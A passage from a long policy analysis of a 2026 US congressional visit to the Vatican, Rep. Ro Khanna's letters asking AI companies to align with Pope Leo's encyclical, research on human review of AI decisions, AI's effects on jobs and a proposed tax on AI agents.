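The full membership is therefore unknown. In May 2025 Speaker Johnson's office announced the size and leader of the delegation to Leo's inaugural Mass as the group set out, but no comparable announcement has come to light for August 2026. The word "bipartisan" reveals little about the membership, since it could mean just one Republican and one Democrat. House members have to disclose foreign travel whether the government or a private sponsor pays, so a complete list of names and dates should eventually be available.

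No public account by Newhouse or any other Republican on the trip has surfaced, and both offices that described the visit belong to Democrats. Khanna used his release to press technology companies on jobs and equality. A Republican who heard the same conversations might have talked mainly about religious freedom in China.

Newhouse, the only Republican known to have taken part, was also unusual among House Republicans. By August 2026 he was one of only two still in office who had voted to impeach Trump in 2021, and he was about to retire, according to *For Republicans planning post-Trump future, one race in Washington is worth watching* (Miller, 2026). Because he wasn't running for re-election, he risked less than most of his colleagues by visiting a pope whom Trump had attacked. His presence made the delegation bipartisan, but it is poor evidence of what other House Republicans thought of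 Leo's views on AI.

### At the general audience

Leo's lesson on 12 August was about the liturgical year, the Church's annual cycle of feasts. He explained why Sunday matters to Christians and asked people to help those who cannot take time off work on Sundays to attend Mass. He touched on technology only when he said that a purely virtual presence cannot replace the Sunday gathering. He greeted groups from Malta and Zimbabwe in English. The Holy See Press Office published the English text of the lesson and greeting, and neither AI nor the US Congress appears in it.

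Any discussion of AI with Leo must therefore have happened in personal conversation. According to Khanna's office, he spoke with the Pope about *Magnifica Humanitas* and praised its calls to protect human dignity. The office did not say exactly where they talked. They most likely spoke during the part of a general audience when some guests greet the Pope individually. The office's release included an image credited to Vatican Media, the Holy See's news service.

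Krishnamoorthi gave Leo a Chicago Cubs jersey with "Da Pope" and the number 267 on it. Leo, who supports the rival White Sox, replied with the result of their game the night before. Krishnamoorthi then asked him for "a little blessing" to improve the Cubs' chances of reaching an all-Chicago World Series. The press release from Krishnamoorthi's office has nothing about AI.

Neither office said how long these conversations lasted, but as described, both could have fitted into two or three minutes. Khanna's staff reported what he said to the Pope but not what the Pope replied. Leo's comment on the White Sox is his only reply in either congressman's account. He may well have said something about AI to Khanna, but nobody has published such a remark.

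The Holy See's records make it unlikely that the members also had a private audience. Its Press Office lists private audiences separately, even on Wednesdays. On Wednesday 19 August, for example, it recorded that Leo had received Cardinal Claudio Gugerotti, who heads the department for the Eastern Churches. It also lists groups of politicians. The Press Office's *Le Udienze* (2026) for 21 August includes the International Catholic Legislators Network, whose members Leo addressed about AI that day. The Italian bulletin for 12 August lists only the general audience, and no entry for the House delegation has turned up on another day.

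GCatholic's *Papal Audiences* (2026), a list compiled outside the Vatican, has no entries between 10 and 19 August, which seems to support the same conclusion. But it is much weaker evidence than the Press Office's own bulletins, because it mostly covers clergy and could have missed a group of legislators. Its entry for 21 August leaves out the Catholic legislators, whom Leo certainly received that day.

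### The meeting with Monsignor Pacho

The delegation's formal talks with the Holy See were with Pacho. Khanna's office listed the subjects as religious freedom in China, foreign policies based on values, and the Pope's leadership on AI. It described the last as a matter of "preserving humanity and preventing the concentration of power as technology develops".

Members of a China committee would have had good reason to visit Pacho even if Leo had never written about AI. The Holy See's agreement with Beijing on bishops gives it contacts that American legislators lack and a reason to be careful in public. Khanna kept working on the subject after he came home. The committee's Democrats announced that he and Representative Jim McGovern would hold a hearing on 15 September about why human rights should be on Trump's agenda with Xi Jinping.

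In his letter to Zuckerberg, Khanna left out China and wrote that he had met the Pope and "senior Vatican leaders" to discuss "the responsible and transparent governance of artificial intelligence". This doesn't necessarily contradict the press release, since he had no reason to tell the head of Meta about Chinese bishops. But the press release is the better guide to the agenda, because the letter alone gives the impression that the whole visit was about AI.

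Andersen reports that the talks covered the risk of a few technology billionaires gaining ever more control over algorithms and data. She does not identify the speakers, but this concentration of power matches the subject Khanna's office gave for the Pacho meeting.

The only public account of the August meeting is a list of subjects from one side. It doesn't show what Pacho answered, whether the members asked him about particular laws, or whether he asked them for anything. When Marco Rubio visited in May, both governments issued summaries, so readers could compare what each chose to mention.

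### The AI expert and Father Benanti

The members also met what Khanna's office called "a leading AI expert" to discuss model distillation, safety guardrails and data centres. All three subjects were already on Congress's agenda.

Distillation matters to the China committee because it is a cheap way to copy much of an expensive model's ability. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. The developer does not need the stronger model's code or the chips used to train it, so export controls on chips cannot fully prevent the copying. POPVOX's *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* records that the committee called its April hearing on China's access to AI "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

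Guardrails are restrictions that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions for making a weapon. A company that uses distillation to copy a model's abilities does not have to copy its guardrails. A legislator worried about safety and one worried about China could therefore have wanted to ask the expert the same questions.

Before the visit, on 6 August, Khanna had introduced a "Data Center Bill of Rights", a resolution meant to give local communities more control over the construction of data centres. It calls for a ban on building them in residential areas or within 2,500 feet (about 760 metres) of homes, schools and hospitals, according to *Press Releases* (2026), from Khanna's office.

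The expert was probably Benanti. Khanna's letter named the Pope, Pacho and Benanti, and his office's release listed the Pope, Pacho and the expert. The description also fits Benanti, who advised Francis and the UN.

The match is still an inference. Khanna introduced the two priests with the word "including", so he may have met other people at the Vatican. He also counted Benanti among "senior Vatican leaders", while his office called the unnamed person an AI expert. It is a little odd that the office withheld the name on 21 August if Khanna had given it to Meta eight days earlier. The expert could have been an engineer or academic who preferred to stay anonymous. The letter is evidence that Khanna met Benanti, but not that the rest of the delegation did.

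### Did the United States ask the Pope for advice?

The headline "The US turns to the Pope for ethical advice on AI" fits the encounter with Leo badly. Seeking advice means asking someone about an unsettled question and being willing to let the answer affect what you do. Khanna praised the Pope's encyclical, but the only request to the Pope in either congressman's account is for a blessing on the Cubs.

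Khanna also probably knew what he wanted to do before he went to Rome. His letter asking Meta how its policies agreed with the encyclical's principles is dated the day after the general audience. He could have written it overnight, but that is less likely. Something he learned in Rome might still have changed the wording.

The strongest connection between the Pope's advice and the visit is that Khanna adopted the advice in Leo's encyclical, published in May, as a standard for technology companies. The headline could be defended on that basis, since people often take advice they did not ask for. But Khanna could have read the encyclical in California, so by that reasoning the headline would have been just as accurate if he had not made the trip.

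The other two meetings fit the idea of seeking advice better. The members may have asked Pacho how governments could stop a few companies from gaining too much power, and as a diplomat he could have told them the Holy See's position. They very likely asked the AI expert questions, since there is little other reason to meet one. If the expert was Benanti, a moral theologian, some of the answers were probably about ethics. But neither adviser was the Pope, and the people seeking advice were a few members of one chamber of Congress.

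Andersen's article supports a different reading from its headline. It does not describe any conversation between the delegation and Leo. It summarises his earlier warnings about AI, and its photograph shows him with journalists in May 2025. She writes that Khanna stressed in the talks that automation should not cause mass unemployment or hit the poorest hardest. She also writes that he hoped to win support for his policies, including a planned tax on AI agents, by linking them to the Pope's warnings. There is no sign that the Pope endorsed any particular policy.

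IANS was more careful. It reported that Khanna had challenged the technology companies after meeting the Pope on a congressional visit, and that the lawmakers had attended the general audience. The article follows the press release almost sentence by sentence, so it does not independently confirm the release. It also makes two small changes. Khanna's office listed national security and competition with China as subjects of the whole trip, while IANS presents them as the focus of the delegation's discussions. The office wrote that members discussed data centres, and IANS wrote that they discussed the expansion of data centres. A journalist working from the IANS article would therefore be further from what the participants reported.

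Vance's 2025 remarks about the Church and moral leadership gave some support to the idea that Washington was looking to Rome for guidance, but he made them fifteen months before the visit, and the delegation did not represent him or the administration. A more accurate headline for August 2026 would have been "Members of Congress discuss AI at the Vatican, and one praises the Pope's encyclical to him". If Newhouse or Pacho later publishes an account saying the members asked for guidance, the headline could say "seek advice on AI" instead of "discuss AI", but calling the members "the US" would still be wrong.

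## The letters to eight technology companies

Khanna's letter to Mark Zuckerberg is dated 13 August 2026, the day after the general audience. His office posted it online and said he had also written to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The letter mentions no Meta product and addresses "companies building AI platforms", so the other seven executives probably received the same text.

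Khanna gave the companies until 1 September, or 19 days, to answer three questions:

1. Which of the company's policies align with human dignity and equality, as he outlines them in the letter?
2. How do those principles show in its decisions about product design, employment, algorithmic accountability and access to AI?
3. Does the company agree with the Pope's emphasis on dignity and equality, and does it accept a social responsibility to uphold them?

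These questions are milder than the publicity about them. In his office's press release, Ro Khanna called on the executives to explain how their policies align with *Magnifica Humanitas*, "including how they will prevent mass unemployment". IANS likewise reported that the executives had to explain how they would protect jobs. The letter warns of mass unemployment, but none of the questions is about preventing it. The first question is about principles "outlined in this letter", so a company can answer without reading the encyclical.

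Khanna signed the letters alone, as the committee's ranking member, and could not compel a reply. A signature from John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, would have carried more weight. The two parties sometimes write together. In November the committee's top Republican and top Democrat jointly asked Mercedes-Benz detailed questions about its ties to China, according to *Media*, a page from Khanna's office.

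Other Democrats had the same difficulty that summer. *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), from Greg Casar's office, announced on 10 August that the Texas congressman and his colleagues were asking Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They had to ask because the majority controls the calendar. On the same day, Vermont senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the danger of losing control of AI. All three also received Khanna's letter within the same week.

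### Two principles and the Pope's five

Khanna wrote that the Pope's framework is based on dignity and equality. The letter includes parts of all five of Leo's criteria under those two names, but does not include any of them in full.

| Leo's principle | What Khanna kept | What he left out |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Technology must serve people, and a person must make decisions that affect someone's life | The warning against treating efficiency as the measure of value (nos. 92–93) |
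| Common good | The benefits of AI should be broadly shared | Goods that exist only between people, such as a healthy public debate |
| Universal destination of goods | A few companies should not control algorithms and data | The limit this places on the right to private property |
| Subsidiarity | Everyone should have a stake in "decision-making power" | Decisions at the lowest suitable level, independent checks and ways to appeal |
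| Solidarity | AI should not deepen the exclusion of minorities and poorer communities | Duties to poorer nations (nos. 178–179) and future generations |

The most important loss is Leo's argument about property. Like Leo, Khanna objects to concentrated control of algorithms and data, but he gives no reason why owners should have to share what they lawfully own. Leo's reason is that the world's goods are meant for everyone. Without it, a company could reply that it already shares the benefits of AI by offering a free chatbot.

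Khanna fears that AI will deprive millions of workers of their "dignity, purpose, and economic security". He also uses "dignity" differently from Leo. In Leo's basic sense of the word, people cannot lose their dignity by losing a job, because it doesn't depend on having one. Taken literally, Khanna's phrase implies that unemployed people are worth less, which Leo denies. Khanna probably meant self-respect and decent living conditions, which unemployment can damage.

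The letters do not mention war, Leo's call to "disarm" AI (no. 110), or his request for politics capable of slowing things down (no. 107). These would have been awkward subjects for a member of a committee on competition with China and for several of the recipients, including Anthropic, which had lost a Pentagon contract over autonomous weapons and surveillance. A question about military uses would have drawn more informative answers from the companies than one about whether they value dignity.

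Khanna devoted a full paragraph to the encyclical's criticism of transhumanism (nos. 115–116), urging people to embrace their "mortality and imperfections". None of his three questions is about transhumanism, although he could have asked about the research on ageing that Google's parent company has long funded.

Khanna's main addition is to call for "a responsible human agent as decision-maker" in five areas: health care, finance, public services, employment and individual freedom. The reasoning comes from no. 99 of the encyclical, where Leo writes that AI cannot bear responsibility for consequences. But Leo's most exact demand for a human decision concerns killing in war. Where AI affects fundamental rights or public goods, he asks for effective oversight, which can be looser. Khanna's demand is the most concrete in the letter, and its effect depends largely on what counts as making a decision.

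### A refused loan

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a month. Its AI system recommends refusing 200 of them, including 20 from people who would have repaid. One of the 20 is a self-employed electrician whose customers pay late every winter. The system treats her irregular income as a sign that she can't afford the loan.

The bank could have its loan officers decide every case with the AI's advice. At 15 minutes per application, this takes 250 hours a month, or the work of about two people. An officer who reads the electrician's file might call her, hear about the late payments and approve the loan. Or the officer might see the word "refuse" at the top of the file and find her irregular income a convincing reason to refuse. A person is responsible for the decision either way, but the electrician gets her loan only if that person thinks independently.

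Bulk approval is much cheaper. A manager spends two hours on the list of 200 refusals and signs it. That leaves 36 seconds for each applicant, enough to read a name and a score but not a file, so the bank will almost certainly refuse the electrician. It can still truthfully say that a human approved every refusal.

In the third arrangement, the AI refuses applicants by itself and anyone may appeal to a person. The appeals officer can spend an hour on the electrician's case and will see her invoices, which the AI never had, but only if the electrician appeals. If only a quarter of the 20 wrongly refused applicants appeal, even a perfect appeals officer will correct only five refusals. If the bank explains its reasons in the refusal letter and encloses a simple form, and three quarters appeal, the number rises to 15. People who are busy, ashamed or unsure of their English will still be more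 likely to give up.

Read literally, Khanna's demand permits bulk approval, because a person formally decides, and forbids the appeals system, because a machine makes the first decision, even though the electrician has a better chance with an appeal. A bank could also combine the arrangements by letting the AI approve clear cases, having officers decide all likely refusals, and keeping an appeal for anyone they turn down. If there were 200 likely refusals a month, spending an hour on each would take the officers less time than reading all 1,000 files.

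### Whether reviewers catch the errors

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested something close to the officer's position. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece marked a piece of student work in their own subject. Each saw a checklist of what the student had got right and wrong, along with a suggested mark of five out of ten. Some teachers marked work that deserved an eight and others marked work that deserved a two, so the suggestion was always wrong. The researchers told some teachers that an AI had given the mark and others that a human colleague had.

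The researchers then measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the correct one. When the suggested mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if teachers believed the suggestion came from an AI (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). When the suggested mark was too generous, the supposed source made no statistically detectable difference. Teachers seem to have taken harshness as a sign that the AI was rigorous and capable. Refusing a loan is also a harsh decision, so a loan officer may defer most to an AI when it recommends refusal, which is when the applicant most needs a second opinion.

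The teachers rated AI less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most did not want to use it. The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers. An employer therefore can't solve the problem by choosing reviewers who distrust AI or know a lot about it. But the 22% is relative to a human colleague, and is not the share of errors that teachers missed. The experiment also covered only one marking task, with an easy checklist and no time pressure, and a bank's files are messier.

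The evidence from hiring is more alarming. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) describes University of Washington experiments in which reviewers followed biased AI recommendations up to 90% of the time. That is the upper end of the results, but it still means a rejected candidate may gain very little from an employer's assurance that a person made the final choice.

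Review can fail even when people do not defer to the AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists AI predictions for some cases and contextual information, which the AI did not have, for others. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but the contextual information did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two overlap. The researchers conclude that unless training can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the AI than to a person assisted by AI.

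This result supports the appeals officer. A manager who looks at the AI's own summary for 36 seconds adds almost nothing to the decision, but a person who sees the electrician's invoices does add something, because the invoices are contextual information.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment also put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. That is reasonable if the AI is confident only when it is right, but otherwise its confident mistakes get the least scrutiny.

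Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports a similar failure in an older experiment with numerical estimates. People who could adjust a recommended estimate made the final figures less accurate. They adjusted recommendations with large errors less often, and by smaller amounts, than those with small errors. The pattern was the same whether the recommendation came from an algorithm or a person, so part of the problem is that people are bad at correcting advice in general. However, people were more willing to use the automated system when a human was involved. A company selling AI therefore has a commercial reason to promise human review even if the reviewers catch very few errors.

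Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a more encouraging field experiment in lending, with results that favour people working with AI over complete trust in the algorithm. Together with the other experiments, it suggests that human review can help, but that its value depends heavily on how an organisation arranges it. Khanna does not specify in his letter how companies should arrange this review.

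### What the demand would have to specify

A law or company policy based on Khanna's demand would need at least these details:

- Which decisions a person sees. A reviewer can't correct an error that never reaches them, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out in a discussion of AI in public services. In the loan example, every likely refusal should reach an officer, while easy approvals need not.
- When the person sees the AI's recommendation. Doctors deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the university's biomedical informatics department. The loan officer should record a provisional decision first.
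- How much time the person has. A maximum number of cases per day would rule out the 36-second review.
- What the person knows and may do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and protection for reviewers' careers when overriding the system slows them down. An officer whose bonus depends on cases closed per hour has a reason to agree with the machine.
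- How anyone will know whether the review works. A bank could slip files with known errors into the queue and publish the share that its officers catch.

The planted errors would also help keep reviewers from getting bored. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes how reviewers stop paying attention if they check a system every day and never find anything wrong. In a survey of 230 American bank professionals by Wolters Kluwer, a business information company, 34% named deference to algorithms as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, the most common answer. The survey measures bankers' worries, not how often they miss errors, but it suggests that a requirement to test reviewers wouldn't surprise them.

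Reviewers can find more biased decisions in the same time if software picks out the most suspicious ones. In a test on hiring systems, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked decisions by how much bias seemed to have affected them. The top 5% contained 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% in a random selection of the same size. If a similar method worked as well for the bank, its staff could check 50 of the 1,000 decisions and find 11 of the 20 wrongly refused applicants, compared with about one in a random check of 50. But another automated system would then be choosing which applicants' cases a person reviews, so it would need testing too.

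Khanna's word "responsible" needs a definition too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a test called tracing, under which somebody is responsible for a system's behaviour only if they understood it and could influence it. The manager with the list of 200 names fails this test. If the bank blames that manager for the electrician's refusal, it is making the manager a scapegoat, and the executive who designed the two-hour review is more plausibly responsible.

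### The replies

None of the eight companies is known to have replied. McLellan reported on the letters on 1 September, the day of the deadline, and mentioned no answers. The press releases that Ro Khanna's office published up to 24 November don't mention any either. Some companies may have answered privately, but Khanna, who had announced the questions to the press, has not used any answers in public.

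Public statements by three of the companies show what an answer could contain. Anthropic could send Khanna its constitution for Claude, a set of written principles. Scientific American explains that the company trains the model to criticise and revise its own answers against these principles. This would be a substantial reply about product design, but it would not show whether a bank that uses Claude leaves the decision to refuse a loan to a person.

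Microsoft could cite the duty of explanation in the Rome Call. It could also cite its chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said that people will delegate broad tasks to AI agents but keep oversight of them, according to Benzinga's *Ro Khanna Urges AI CEOs to Follow Pope Leo XIV's Warning*. The same article reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that no single company or country should control AI, which fits Khanna's principle of equality. But neither remark is a policy that an outsider could check, since Nadella was making a prediction and Altman was stating an aspiration.

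The answers from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Nvidia would depend on each company's business. Amazon could describe how it uses AI to manage its very large workforce. Nvidia mainly sells chips and has little control over who uses them to refuse a loan, so it might reasonably say that most of the letter concerns its customers.

### Whether the questions could tell companies apart

An AI company that sells software to banks might require its customers to have a trained officer examine every likely refusal, and cancel the contract if they don't. Another might recommend "appropriate human oversight" in its terms of use and never check. Both could answer Khanna's first question by saying they have a policy of human responsibility for consequential decisions, and his second with a page about design reviews and an ethics committee. Both would certainly agree with the Pope on the third. The stricter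 company might volunteer more detail, but the other could do the same if it had better writers.

The third question is the weakest because hardly any chief executive would tell a congressman that the company opposes human dignity. A company could also answer yes while seriously disagreeing with the encyclical. In *NYT*, an article for the newsletter Letters from Leo, Hale (2026) relays a New York Times report that Christopher Olah of Anthropic saw the text days before its launch and proposed withdrawing from the event because of what Leo had written about AI consciousness. Anthropic could still honestly tell Khanna that it supports dignity and equality.

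Even sincere agreement is a poor predictor of how a company will act, given the commercial pressures on AI laboratories that Olah described at the launch. Khanna could have asked about those pressures, for instance whether executives' pay depends on how fast their company releases new models.

The second question, about "algorithmic accountability", is the most useful because a company can at least answer it by describing what it does. It would work better with a fixed format for answers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a format for describing human oversight and applies it to software that scores recorded job interviews. The description covers the purpose of the task, the risk of unfair discrimination, the data behind the scores, and how much the AI does without a person. If all eight companies had described their own hiring this way, Khanna could have compared their answers line by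 line.

The demand also doesn't fit its recipients well, because the eight companies mostly supply the technology, while banks, insurers, hospitals and employers make the decisions to turn people down. A supplier can influence its customers through contracts and product design, but Khanna didn't ask specifically about either. He could have also written to the country's largest banks and health insurers.

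Khanna's office wrote sharper questions the same day in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which had the same 1 September deadline. Khanna asked the government to justify removing two named officials from the leadership of its AI testing body, according to the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. He also asked whether that body would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. A reader can tell whether Lutnick has answered these questions and can later check whether his answers were true.

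A month earlier, civil rights groups had shown how to make demands for equality just as specific. In a letter to a House Democratic commission on AI, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and its allies asked for mandatory bias testing, strong enforcement and remedies. They also wanted Congress to write disparate impact liability into law, which would make an organisation answerable for practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even unintentionally. Khanna could have asked the companies whether they test for such harm and, if so, for their latest results.

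The broad questions do have one use. An executive who accepts a social responsibility in writing can expect to hear the sentence again at a congressional hearing, and some of Khanna's colleagues were already asking for hearings. But he would need narrower questions to find out which companies keep their word:

- In the past year, how many job applicants did your company reject without a person reading the application?
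- Do you require customers who use your AI to refuse loans, insurance claims or public benefits to offer a human review, and how many have you cut off for failing to do so?
- When reviewers check your system's recommendations, what share of deliberately planted errors do they catch?
- Will you publish the values you train into your models and let outsiders dispute them, as Leo asks in no. 107?

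## Jobs, inequality and the proposed tax on AI agents

Khanna warned the eight companies that AI could leave millions of people without work, and he wants Congress to tax the technology. Such warnings combine three fears that need separate evidence. The first is mass unemployment, in which jobs disappear across the economy faster than new ones appear. The second is harm to particular groups, such as graduates looking for a first office job, while total employment holds up. The third is that income could shift from workers to company owners, even if everybody kept a job.

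### Mass unemployment

American payrolls showed no sign of mass unemployment by the middle of 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses anonymous records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample follows the same firms monthly from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how far a language model could automate the work.

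Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. These figures probably overstate job growth because the sample leaves out firms that closed during the period, but a general collapse of office work would still show up.

The French evidence is similar. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms have adopted it only modestly. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms from early 2026. Two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

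Khanna often quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and none of this disproves it. AI agents improved quickly during 2026, and the June payrolls mostly reflect staffing decisions that managers made when the systems were weaker. Mass unemployment had not begun, but governments have good reason to prepare for it.

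### Young workers in exposed jobs

The evidence of harm to young workers is much stronger. In the ADP sample, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The same gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

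The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, since departures from exposed jobs did not increase. Much of the harm falls on people who never had the job, whom a count of AI layoffs would not include. The declines are largest in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people use it mainly to assist their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from years of practice less easily than knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate offers.

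They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and three of their own checks justify the caution:

- Education. In a related comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. The pandemic may have damaged graduates' education, which would be a rival explanation. But AI may also hurt graduates precisely because it has learned what universities teach.
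- Earlier trends. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. Only the last 17 points take it below its level before the pandemic.
- National data. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in a large government survey, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. ADP's sample contains too many large firms and too many exposed occupations.

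Higher interest rates could also explain weak hiring. Adjusting for them barely changes the result, but the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020. Those responses were mostly in industries that produce goods, so the adjustment may miss some of the effect on office work.

SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that researchers have found similar effects in Britain on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI. DG Trésor also thinks some trends could be linked to AI, though it has doubts about the total effect.

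American youth unemployment was 7.6% in April 2026, down from a peak of 9.2% the year before, Fortune (2026) reported. This is compatible with the ADP results, because a graduate who takes a job in a restaurant instead of an accounts office still counts as employed. AI probably explains part of the gap, since interest rates alone would not specifically affect the jobs that people use AI to automate, but nobody has established how much. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in the summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

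### From wages to profits

The share of US gross domestic income that goes to employee pay and benefits has fallen from well over half in about 1970 to roughly half now.

Workers' pay can rise even as their share of national income falls. If national income grows from 100 to 110 while pay grows from 50 to 54, workers earn 8% more but their share falls from 50% to 49.1%. Besides profits, the rest of national income includes rents, the wear on machinery, some taxes, and the earnings of the self-employed.

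Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have caused that part. A larger fall in industries that use AI heavily than in similar industries that do not would be evidence of a more recent effect. In the ADP records, base pay has changed by about the same amount in jobs more and less exposed to AI. But these records are of little help because they exclude bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

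Khanna's favourite evidence concerns wealth. In *AI for the People*, an April manifesto for The Nation, Khanna (2026) cites the economist Gabriel Zucman for the claim that about 19 billionaires own $3.3 trillion, equal to 10% of a year's American output. In a Fox News article adapted from a February speech, he gives $3.4 trillion and 12.5%. Those figures imply annual output of only about $27 trillion, which is too low, so the Nation's version is more plausible. Both versions describe very concentrated wealth, much of it in technology shares. But share prices depend on expected profits, so they are better evidence of who will gain if AI succeeds than of what workers have already lost.

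### Khanna's tax and the bill he joined

In the February speech, months before he went to Rome, Khanna complained of the tax code's "anti-human bias" and proposed a "token tax" on businesses whose use of AI displaces workers. Tokens are the small units of data that AI models process, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Khanna wanted this tax and a wealth tax to pay for public service jobs.

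Khanna has described the tax differently elsewhere. PolitiQuote's *Ro Khanna* transcribes an interview in which he said "Let's have a tax on agentic AI" and pointed out that anyone who hires a human assistant must pay payroll tax and health insurance. In another appearance, transcribed in Grabien's *Ro Khanna*, he wants to tax the use of AI and robots "so that we incentivize human hiring". These would be different taxes, because a warehouse robot may use no tokens, and a clerk who asks a chatbot to improve a letter uses tokens without using an agent.

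On 15 August, Andersen reported that Khanna planned to propose a tax on the use of autonomous AI agents, to give companies a reason to keep human workers. No such bill of his own has come to light. The press releases that the Office of Rep. Ro Khanna (2026) published between 28 July and 24 November announce several bills, including one on child care, but no AI tax. The releases are not a complete record of his bills, but Khanna represents Silicon Valley and would have had little reason not to announce a bill on taxing AI.

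Democrats Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* on 6 August, according to the official record (U.S. Congress, 2026). PRIA's policy tracker page on the bill lists Khanna as a cosponsor from 20 August, eight days after the general audience.

The bill would tax companies that develop or sell access to large general-purpose models. Each company would owe 2% of the value of the tokens it processes or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is more. These rates would rise if unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, exceeded 5%. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, towns, schools and charities to hire people full-time for work such as child care and house building. The bill went to two House committees, and PRIA records no vote on it. It will lapse when this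 Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Khanna still supports the idea. In early December he told a shadow hearing that Congress had to regulate and tax AI to protect jobs, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026). A shadow hearing is an unofficial session that the minority party holds.

### What tax would save a clerk's job?

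A tax on AI agents can raise money without affecting whether employers replace workers. To make an employer keep a worker, the tax has to close the gap between the worker's cost and the agent's.

Suppose a freight company employs ten clerks to check invoices. Each clerk costs $36 an hour, including payroll tax and insurance, and checks six invoices an hour, so each invoice costs $6 to check. An AI agent can do the work equally well for $2.50 per invoice, plus $1 for a person to review doubtful cases and correct mistakes, for a total of $3.50. Assume that the AI supplier adds the full amount of any tax to its price.

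The break-even tax is the clerk's cost minus the agent's total cost, or $6.00 − $3.50 = $2.50 per invoice. The supplier's price is also $2.50, so the break-even rate is 100% of that price. At a lower rate, the company saves money by replacing the clerks.

Now suppose the price of AI falls by 90%, to 25 cents per invoice, while everything else stays the same.

| Cost per invoice | Before the fall | After the fall |
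|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Agent, no tax | $3.50 | $1.25 |
| Agent with a 3% tax | $3.58 | $1.26 |
| Agent with a 100% tax | $6.00 | $1.50 |
| Agent with a fixed $2.50 tax | $6.00 | $3.75 |
| Break-even tax | $2.50 (100%) | $4.75 (1,900%) |

The percentage tax shrinks as the price of the AI falls, and soon adds only 25 cents. The fixed tax stays the same but also fails to protect the clerks' jobs, because even with the tax, the agent now costs $2.25 less than the clerk. To save those jobs, Congress would have to raise the fixed tax to $4.75, which is 19 times the price of the AI, and raise it again after each further price cut.

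A fixed tax also needs a definition of a task. If the law taxed each task, the supplier could sell "one month's invoices" as a single task and pay $2.50 for all of them. Taxing each token would prevent this, but a newer model that used half as many tokens per invoice would halve the tax on each invoice.

The 3% rate in Casar's bill would add less than eight cents per invoice even before the price fall. It would change the freight company's decision only if the AI cost between about $4.85 and $5.00. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amodei has suggested a tax at the same rate on revenue from the use of models, and that Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo said his firm would pay 10% on its AI tokens. At these rates, such taxes would raise revenue but do little of what Khanna reportedly wants an agent tax to do.

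### The case for taxing automation

The best argument for a tax is that the tax system already favours machines. Khanna cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that companies pay as much as 30% in taxes on human labour and 5% or less on digital tools. On Fox News he put the second figure at about zero, but the argument works with either figure.

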